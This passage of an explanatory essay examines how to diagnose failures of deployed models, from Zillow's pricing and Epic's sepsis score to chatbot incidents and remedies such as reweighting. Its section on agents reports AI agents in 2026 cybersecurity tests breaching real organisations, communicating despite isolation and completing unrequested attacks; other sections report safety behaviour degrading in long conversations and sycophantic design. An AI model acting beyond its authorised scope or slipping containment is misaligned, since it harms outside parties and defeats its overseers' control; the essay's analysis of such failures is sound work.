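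Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, refused to blame a changing world, although this looks like a clear case of one. He said that Zillow could have blamed rare events and adjusted its models, but that it would be "naive" to assume such events wouldn't happen again. By his account, the company had started the business in the mistaken belief that it could forecast prices accurately enough. A test on earlier booms and slumps would have been more useful than one on homes for sale in the calmer market of 2018, which might not have revealed the mistake. However, Barton said that Zillow had run many simulations on historical data and that the price rise of 2021 was unprecedented.

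Sellers' choices are another possible cause. An owner usually knows facts about a home that are missing from the model's data, such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours, and can refuse a low offer. For example, a company might use a model to make offers on 900 homes worth $300,000 each. If the model values a third of them at $285,000, a third at $300,000 and a third at $315,000, its errors average zero. But if only the owners with the highest offers accept, the company overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys. The model would pass a release-day test on all 900 homes but fail one on the 300 the company bought.

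Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it, so such selection could have been substantial. But owners also refuse fair offers when they hope to get more on the open market, so the low acceptance rate doesn't prove that selection occurred. Selection alone also doesn't explain the timing well, because it should have reduced profits in every quarter, and Zillow made 5.76% per home in the spring. Rapidly rising prices may have hidden the overpayments until then.

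Shareholders who sued Zillow give a third explanation, that managers raised the bids. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington that let most of the case go ahead, sets out their claims. Zillow was missing its targets for buying homes and began a programme, "Project Ketchup", that added "overlays" to the prices its algorithm and analysts suggested. Between about June and August 2021, the overlays allegedly raised offers by an average of 4% to 8%. The shareholders also claim that Zillow pressed contractors to do more renovations for less money, so many refused the work and unsold homes piled up.

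These are allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. Zillow's use of overlays seems undisputed. According to the appeal court's ruling, included in an appendix that Zillow (2026) filed with the Supreme Court, Zillow argued that it did not reveal the overlays until later in November 2021. A 2024 order in the same appendix describes increases of up to 7% and a more than doubling of purchases in a single quarter after the overlays began.

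If the figures of 4% to 8% are right, the overlays could account for between a third and two thirds of the fall in the result per home, which was about 12 percentage points between the second quarter and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast. This comparison is rough, because some homes sold in the fourth quarter may have had no overlay. The overlays may also have been reasonable at first. Former employees said that the algorithm had been underestimating price rises. If so, the higher bids corrected that error in June and became too high when the market slowed.

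The release-day test is little help in judging a manager's decision to override a model. If the overlays caused most of the overpayment, neither "shift" nor "biased data" correctly describes the failure, even though the slowdown made it worse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

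In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published the best-known outside test of this first version. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. It gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time (an AUC of 0.63), not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model.

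A change in the world is unlikely to explain why Epic's figures were so much better than the study's, because the study began in the year of release and ended before COVID-19. It comes close to testing the system as released, though at only one hospital. Several other explanations remain, and all of them concern conditions that existed at release.

The model's accuracy varies between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the first version silently at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUC ranged from 0.65, about as bad as in the 2021 study, to 0.84, as good as Epic had claimed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range for earlier outside tests, from 0.47 to 0.83. The tests also took place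 in different settings. For example, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments. Because the results vary so much, asking whether the model was fit at release makes sense only for a particular kind of hospital.

The definition of sepsis also matters. Wong and colleagues suspect that Epic evaluated the first version of its sepsis model against nonclinical labels, which may not match a patient's signs of infection and organ failure. That would be label bias, and it would have been present from the first day hospitals used the model.

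Some of the model's inputs may have reflected what doctors already suspected. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. For example, a doctor might order antibiotics for suspected sepsis at 10:00, before the model's score jumps at 10:15 and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00. The model would appear to have given almost four hours' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. To check for this, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Under this rule, the first version's performance fell below even a moderate level.

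Epic's preferred explanation was local configuration, which could affect the number of alerts. In the 2026 study, Epic's second version caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold score of 14 in Michigan and 37 in the Emory hospitals in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had far too many alerts or far too few. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, so a better threshold could not have raised the 0.63. Epic's reply could explain that figure only if tuning meant refitting the model to the hospital's own patients.

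The second version, released in 2022, allows exactly that. Epic replaced the old formula, a form of logistic regression, with a large set of small decision trees whose results add up to a score, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past records. Wong and colleagues write that the new version also addresses the earlier problems of method. They tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, starting immediately after each health system switched it on:

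| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| AUC, scores before doctors acted | Not even moderate | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

(The last row assumes a threshold that catches 60% of cases.) Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the outside result matched the developer's. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and for that reason the study had to leave out 30% of the Michigan patients with sepsis.

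The improvement suggests that the first version had faults that Epic could have avoided. It doesn't show which fault mattered most, because Epic changed several things at once and all four health systems tuned the new model before using it. The study also doesn't show how an untuned second version would perform.

### When training leaves the outcome to chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the training data often don't determine how a model behaves, though both sides in a dispute over timing tend to assume they do. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (cases from the same source that the developer kept back for testing) but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models more or less at random.

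Researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the *random seed*, a number that sets chance details such as the model's starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the fifty models had almost identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

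Medical models behaved similarly. Ten models for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. The researchers also trained models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, then changed the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that weren't relevant to the diagnosis. Two models with different starting values both changed their predictions, but one relied on these details much more than the other. A new model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary data, so relying on it had not improved accuracy there.

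Comparing the performance of identically trained models helps to distinguish this problem from biased data. If doctors draw ink marks around the moles they find suspicious, training on the photographs encourages every model to rely on the ink, and D'Amour and colleagues would expect them all to fail when the ink is missing. If only some copies fail, the training data did not make the failure inevitable.

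An underspecified model can pass its test at release and fail a year later. The engineer would call this distribution shift, and she would be right that nothing went wrong until the world changed. But another model from the same training process, which performed just as well at release, might have handled the change. The weakness was therefore there from the beginning, and a test on a representative sample of cases from that time could not have revealed it. To find it, the developer would have needed a *stress test*, which checks the model on inputs chosen to be difficult, such as images from a new camera.

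Flu Trends probably had this problem, although Lazer and colleagues don't use the term. With 50 million candidate search terms and 1,152 data points, many other sets of 45 search terms would presumably have fitted about as well, and some might have tracked the 2009 pandemic better.

Underspecification explains only a small part of the accuracy lost in the experiment on photographs. Pixelation lowered the average model's accuracy by 56 points, while two typical copies differed by only a few. All fifty models did badly, so most of the loss was due to the change in the images and not to an unlucky seed. Later work points in the same direction. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of model and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, with exceptions that included some artificial image corruptions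 and tissue slides from new hospitals. This is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues because they compared models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely.

### Who holds the missing evidence

Google could settle most of the argument about Flu Trends. It has the 45 search terms and the dates of every change to its search engine. If it introduced the suggested searches to some people before others and kept those records, it could run the model separately on each group. An overestimate only among people who saw the suggestions would confirm that Google's changes caused it. If both groups showed the same overestimate, news coverage or a poor choice of terms would be the more likely cause.

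For Zillow, the useful records are each home's forecast, overlay and final offer, and the owner's answer, all of which the company should have. Public registers in many states give the later sale prices of homes whose owners refused. If those homes later sold for more than Zillow's forecasts while the purchased ones sold for less, sellers were choosing the generous offers. Removing the overlays from the recorded bids would show roughly how much the managers' decision cost, at least on homes whose owners would still have sold. Some of these records may become public at the shareholders' trial, which a judge has scheduled for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

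In Epic's case, the evidence is split between the company, which has the data and labels it used to build the first version, and the hospitals, which have their patients' records. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a hospital could run it on records from 2018 and from today to see whether it has become worse. With Epic's help, the hospital could also refit the model without antibiotics, and then with a clinical definition of sepsis, to measure the effect of each change. Doctors would have to review a sample of the cases by hand because, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, even the clinical criteria in their study agree only imperfectly with a physician's judgement.

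## Disagreement over general-purpose models: what is outside their training or their purpose?

Epic built its sepsis model on hospital records to predict one condition in hospital patients, so outsiders could at least ask whether Michigan's patients resembled those in Epic's data. They have far less to compare with when they assess a *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text and seldom describe those collections in detail. They sell the models for writing, programming, advice and almost any other task that involves language.

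Suppose the clinic's staff stop using the classifier and ask a chatbot about their patients instead, and it gives poor answers about older patients. The engineer can't compare the clinic's age mix with the training data, because she doesn't know what the chatbot was trained on. The lawyer has no age limit to point to. Any use not listed in the classifier's specification was off-label, whereas a chatbot's usage policy allows nearly everything the developer doesn't forbid.

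### Where the line could run

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in ordinary text. People or other models then rate its answers, and the developer trains it to give answers like the highly rated ones. The later stages include safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and respond carefully to others. A conversation can resemble text from the first stage but nothing in the safety training. The internet contains many long quarrels, so a chatbot that returns an insult is continuing a pattern from the first stage. But if its safety training consisted mostly of short, polite exchanges, a two-hour argument is outside that training.

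"Out of distribution" can therefore mean outside the conversations that the safety training and the tests covered. To use invented figures, suppose a chatbot's replies break its safety rules in 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones. If only 1% of the test conversations are long, the developer measures a failure rate of

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 1.2%

For a user who has long conversations 80% of the time, the rate is 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 20% = 16.2%. This is the same problem as in the clinic example, except that the difference is in conversation length rather than age.

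The comparison with the test data has to use whole conversations. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. Each message might therefore resemble the test data even though the conversation as a whole does not. No test can include all possible conversations, so a critic can always find a gap, and usually only the developer knows how large it is.

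The usage policy is easier to apply, because it is public and has a date. A deployer can also narrow the purpose. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a car dealership instructs a model to act as a car salesman, although the model may still answer unrelated questions. A question about tax law is then outside the dealership's purpose, though perhaps not the developer's. Developers write usage policies themselves, which is a weakness. A ban on certain topics may also do little to help a court decide whether the product is suitable for a lonely user who hasn't yet raised any of them.

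A third option is to ask what the company led people to expect. The EU's definition of intended purpose already includes promotional material, but chatbot advertising can be very broad. For example, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it builds ChatGPT to help people "thrive in all the ways you want", which seems to exclude no legal use.

Outsiders seldom have the evidence for the first approach, and this affects the public statistics. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 public incidents and linked most of them to failures in how people used the systems. But the study relied on public reports and could not examine the systems' components. Journalists can often find out what a user typed, but hardly ever what the safety training left out. The study's two source databases also define an incident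 as a single event, so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over months of conversation. The count is therefore weak evidence that users are the main cause.

### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Within days users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot's replies were hostile or threatening. About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft added that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot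 for "social entertainment".

The post combines a kind of distribution shift (long sessions), something close to hostile use (provocation) and off-label use (entertainment). Microsoft could have tested the first two separately, with long friendly conversations and short hostile ones. It soon limited each conversation to five questions, but fewer hostile replies after that would not have shown which explanation was right, because by Microsoft's own account provoking the chatbot took a lot of prompting, which the limit also restricted.

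Bing also made factual errors that neither conversation length nor provocation explains. Fortune (2023) reported that it got basic questions about the current year and financial calculations wrong, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, pointed out that Microsoft's launch demonstration had contained errors. Search was the product's central purpose, so these failures were within its intended use. Microsoft treated them as a separate problem and planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about figures such as those in financial reports.

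The claim about unforeseen use is the weakest. Microsoft had advertised a chat function and a tool to "spark your creativity", so it should have expected people to chat for fun. After Tay, it also had good reason to expect users to provoke the chatbot. Willison called the product one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" applications of AI so far, which puts the fault in the decision to use such a model for search.

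### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". In the *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also allege that in the year before he died, OpenAI loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

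On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes OpenAI's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates OpenAI's safeguards. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes a second cause from the same statement. A separate classifier, meant to block dangerous content, sometimes underestimated how serious it was.

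In a court filing three months later, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that anything caused it, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Its terms of use prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it.

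The August statement doesn't strictly contradict the court defence, because OpenAI described a general weakness and did not say that it had affected Raine. Even if the weakness did produce harmful replies, a court would still have to decide whether those replies contributed to his death. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the August statement if OpenAI already knew in the spring that people in distress relied on ChatGPT. Both of the company's August posts came after Raine's death, so establishing what it knew or had promised while he was using the product would take other evidence, such as internal messages and earlier advertising. The terms of use are limited evidence on foreseeability, because a person in crisis is the kind of user who might break a rule against discussing self-harm.

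The published message counts don't settle much either. The family says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. Some of those mentions may be in the messages that, according to OpenAI, directed him to help. It would be more useful to know how the replies changed as the conversations grew longer. If referrals to help became rarer and unsafe answers more common, the pattern would match the weakness OpenAI described. If unsafe answers were equally common in short conversations, length would not be the explanation. OpenAI filed the full chat history under seal, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) stresses that such cases involve private information.

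OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 can't explain Raine's case, because he had died two weeks earlier. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases claim more broadly that a system OpenAI had optimised to please its users would reinforce the beliefs of vulnerable people. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) summarises this claim as "sycophantic design". If the plaintiffs are right, the long conversations exposed a flaw that was there at release.

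Later tests give some support to the idea that safety training had covered long conversations poorly. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training and other changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. It did not publish the starting rates, so if the 50% is a relative improvement, the rate could have risen from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI designed the tests itself and ran them on later models, so they don't show what went wrong in Raine's conversations.

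No court has settled the dispute. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes Raine's case among the lawsuits that a single judge will handle together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 of them in February, when the court paused them until it had assigned a trial judge. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

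The judge may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product at all, since product liability law generally doesn't apply to services. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in these cases. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI made the same argument in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. But in a similar case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families would have to rely on claims such as ordinary negligence.

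### Grok: altered instructions or manipulative users

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on his social network, X. In May 2025 it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic.

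This explanation fits the evidence well, because a shift in users' questions would hardly have produced the same topic in so many unrelated conversations. It does not establish who changed Grok's instructions or why xAI's controls allowed it. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for a similar incident, in which Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Critics therefore saw a management problem. If an employee did act against the company's wishes, the change might also count as an insider attack.

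In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. Musk first said Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. A few days later xAI said a software update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These included instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok answered and not to fear offending people. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that it had found the responsible lines by testing the instructions in different combinations.

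Both accounts can be true, since instructions to copy users' tone would make a chatbot easier to manipulate. But they suggest that different parties are responsible. Critics also pointed out that, shortly before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. In their view, xAI had deliberately moved Grok in this direction and users only pushed it further.

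The dispute in January 2026 was over users asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures. Musk warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences. He said that Grok produced images only on request and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes had unexpected results. That month, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations into the company's own preparations. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it introduced Grok's functions.

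Hacking could explain a few exceptions but not a routine result, so the number of images matters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. The group defined "sexualised" broadly, and many of the images were probably legal, but the estimate still suggests that ordinary requests were usually enough to produce them. xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator in 2025, so users had some reason to think that sexual content was part of the product.

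### When a model only seems to have drifted

People in these disputes agreed that the replies were bad, but sometimes a model appears to get worse because of how it is measured. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On their account, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and only their usual answer had changed. A program that answers "prime" to everything would score 100% on the original test and 50% on a balanced one.

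Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime and reported 84% accuracy for March and 51% for June. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the March version must have been right on about 70% of the other numbers (the average of 97.6% and 70.4% is 84%), which is much better than the critics found. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about the numbers and prompts each side used. The June version's accuracy was close to chance in both. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version's weaker response to requests to work step by step.

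They had also reported that only 10% of the June version's programs ran without changes, down from 52% in March. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version often added formatting marks around the code, which stopped the programs from running in the researchers' test although the code itself might have been correct.

None of this would be distribution shift in the usual sense, because the questions stayed the same and OpenAI changed the model. But a change in answers does not necessarily mean that the developer changed the model. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and some suspected the company of reducing quality to save computing power. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied this and described three overlapping infrastructure faults. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, another corrupted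 the output, sometimes putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and the third was an error in the software that selects the next word.

These are pipeline faults, and they were hard to recognise. The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. The system tended to send later requests from the same user to the same servers, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

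### Agents that left their tests

The same attribution problem arose with AI agents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests. The developers were running these agents themselves, so neither outside attackers nor customer misuse explains the breaches.

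Anthropic's account emphasised the tests. The evaluations had been running with the wrong configuration since April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave more attention to the agents in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. It also found that the agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, which points to weak containment as well.

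A badly configured test can give an agent access to an outside system, but the agent still has to use that access, so the test and the agent's behaviour can both contribute to a failure. OpenAI later seems to have treated both as problems. After a further incident in September, it said it would resume training only with additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

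An investigator can measure the model's contribution by changing the model and keeping the environment the same. The UK's AI Security Institute made such a comparison in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the difference comes from the models. It might reflect ability more than inclination, though, because the figures count completed attacks, and the older model may have tried just as often and failed.

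### What disclosure would make the claims testable

Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result within days because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-4 to paying customers. Outsiders could not make a similar check on Claude, where the faults were in the servers. A company that blames an update, or denies one, should therefore keep dated copies of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it, and let an independent investigator use them.

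With such copies, the investigator could test xAI's two explanations from July 2025 by replaying posts with and without the old instructions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share of replies with extremist content | Neutral posts | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 0% | 1% |
| Old instructions | 2% | 30% |

Neither provocation alone nor the instructions alone would then explain much of the harm. Most of it would come from the combination, so "users manipulated it" would be a misleading summary. If provocative posts produced a 30% rate under both sets of instructions, the update would not be to blame. The same design would work for Bing, comparing long and short conversations instead of the two sets of instructions.

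For disputes like Raine's, developers would have to publish their safety results by length of conversation, with the number of test cases and the actual failure rates. A reader could then see whether the company had tested conversations of several hundred messages. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a list of data sources doesn't show how many long conversations the safety training included.

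Besides the policies and advertising of the time, the most useful evidence about purpose would be internal estimates of how many people used the product for emotional support. If OpenAI's estimates from early 2025 showed that many did, the company could hardly call this use unforeseeable. For the agent incidents, investigators need the test's intended limits, its actual configuration and a count of attempts as well as successes. Much of this material is private or could help attackers, so a court or an independent reviewer may have to examine it in confidence and publish only the findings.

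## Disagreement over remedies: how much depends on the diagnosis?

Investigating a failed AI system can take months, and its operators have to decide what to do with it in the meantime. Some researchers would identify the cause before choosing a remedy. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn that a repair meant for a different kind of shift may at best achieve nothing and at worst severely harm the model. The opposing view is that the most urgent steps, such as restricting the system's use, help under almost any diagnosis.

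The table separates containment, which limits the harm now, from the lasting repair.

| Diagnosis | First containment step | Lasting repair | Who can carry it out | Sign that it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Have a person check the kinds of case that have become common | Reweight the training data, or collect cases where there are too few | Developer, with input data from the deployer | Fewer errors on those cases in a labelled sample |
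| Label shift | Confirm predictions before acting on them | Adjust the predictions to the new outcome frequency | Developer, or a deployer with access to the scores | Of the people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome |
| Concept drift | Return the affected decisions to people | Retrain on fresh labels, or add a missing input | Developer, with labels from the deployer | Accuracy recovers on cases from after the change |
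| Subpopulation shift | Have a person check the worst-served group | Collect more cases from that group, or use group-robust training | Developer | The worst group's error falls, not just the average |
| Unrepresentative data | Limit use to well-represented groups | Collect the missing cases | Developer | Good results on a random sample of the intended population |
| Label bias | Stop deciding on the score alone | Relabel by one standard, or redefine the target | Developer, with experts in the subject | Closer agreement with an independent measure, such as biopsies |
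| Hostile use | Block the accounts and stop the system from learning | Access control, records of where data came from, removal of the weakness | Deployer for access, developer for the model and data | New variations of the attack fail too |
| Off-label use | Stop the use | Enforce the limit in software, or validate the system for the wider use | Deployer, then developer | No excluded cases in the logs, or a good result in the validation |
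| Pipeline fault | Return to the last working version or to manual work | Correct the software, settings or sensor, and add an automatic check | Whoever runs the faulty part | The same raw input gives the right output again |

In seven of the nine rows, the first step is to use the system less or have a person check it, but the lasting repairs have much less in common.

### Reweighting the old data

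If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer may be able to reuse the old training data. In *importance weighting*, each training case counts according to how common such cases are in use, q(x), compared with training, p(x):

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

At the clinic, younger patients get a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 and older ones 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. A mistake on an older patient then counts more than nine times as much in training as a mistake on a younger one.

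The weights change how much each record counts in training but add no information. Suppose the company has 1,000 records, 200 of them from older patients. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 390, so the weighted records are worth roughly as much as 390 records with the clinic's own age mix. If only one of the 1,000 patients were older, that patient's record would get a weight of 700 and make up 70% of the weighted data. If none were, p(x) would be zero and the weight undefined. The company would then have to collect new cases, because no formula can recover what illness looks like in older patients from records that include none.

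The census experiments by Cai and colleagues include both situations. When people aged 25 or under were over-represented in the training data, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the researchers trained a new model on people of all ages, and accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. They created both shifts themselves and chose each repair to match, so the figures show that a matched repair can work, but they don't measure how badly a mismatched one would have done.

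A developer who can't predict the next mix of patients can use *group-robust training*, which minimises the error in the worst-served group instead of the average error. For example, it might produce a classifier that is right for 90% of younger patients and 85% of older ones, instead of 95% and 75%. Accuracy on the company's 80/20 mix would fall from 91% to 89%, but at the clinic it would rise from 81% to 86.5%. This would help whether the engineer or the manager is right about when the patients became older. It would not help with label bias, because the developer would be measuring the worst group's error against incorrect labels.

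Comparisons of robust-training methods have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others. Cai and colleagues cite a comparison by Sagawa and colleagues on satellite images, in which special training methods did not meaningfully outperform ordinary training.

### Correcting for a new outcome frequency

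Label shift is easier to repair, because the developer can adjust the model's output without retraining it. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of healthy people (its specificity). If 20% of patients are ill, then among 1,000 patients, 160 ill people and 80 healthy people test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 160/240 = 66.7% chance of being ill, or odds of 2 to 1.

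Now the share of ill patients falls to 5%. The odds of illness before the test fall from 20:80, or 1/4, to 5:95, or 1/19. Under label shift, the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a positive test raises the odds by the same factor as before. The odds after a positive test therefore fall in the same proportion as the odds before it:

new odds = 2 × (1/19) / (1/4) = 8/19

new risk = 8 / (8 + 19) = 29.6%

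Counting patients gives the same answer, since 40 ill and 95 healthy people per thousand now test positive, and 40/135 is 29.6%.

The clinic doesn't need to know the new frequency in advance. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the model's predictions on unlabelled cases. Here, the share of positive tests falls from 24% to 13.5%. If π is the new share of ill patients, then

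0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.135

so π = 5%. With more than two outcomes, the equation becomes a system of equations based on the model's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it predicts each outcome for each true one.

The method works even with an inaccurate model, as long as the model's predictions differ enough between outcomes and the training data include every outcome. But a weak test makes the estimate unstable. In the example, a one-point error in the share of positive tests moves the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. If the test were positive in 30% of ill people and 25% of healthy ones, the same error would move it by 20 points.

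The correction also depends entirely on assuming label shift. Suppose instead that a specialist centre opens nearby and takes about half of the people with positive tests, without knowing who is ill. The share of positive tests at the clinic again falls from 24% to about 13.5%. But the remaining patients with positive tests are as likely to be ill as before, so this is covariate shift and the right figure is still 66.7%. Lipton and colleagues' method would estimate a prevalence of 5%, and the correction would put these patients' risk at 29.6%.

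| Among the 135 positive tests per 1,000 patients | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 90 |
| Healthy | 95 | 45 |

Suppose the clinic treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. It treats all 135 people without the correction and none with it. If the change was covariate shift, applying the correction leaves 90 ill people untreated to spare 45 healthy ones. If it was label shift, omitting the correction means treating 95 healthy people to reach 40 ill ones.

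### Repairs to labels, access and use

Neither kind of reweighting corrects for a change in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and outcomes. When that relation changes, the developer needs new labels or, as in the West Virginia experiment, an input that was missing.

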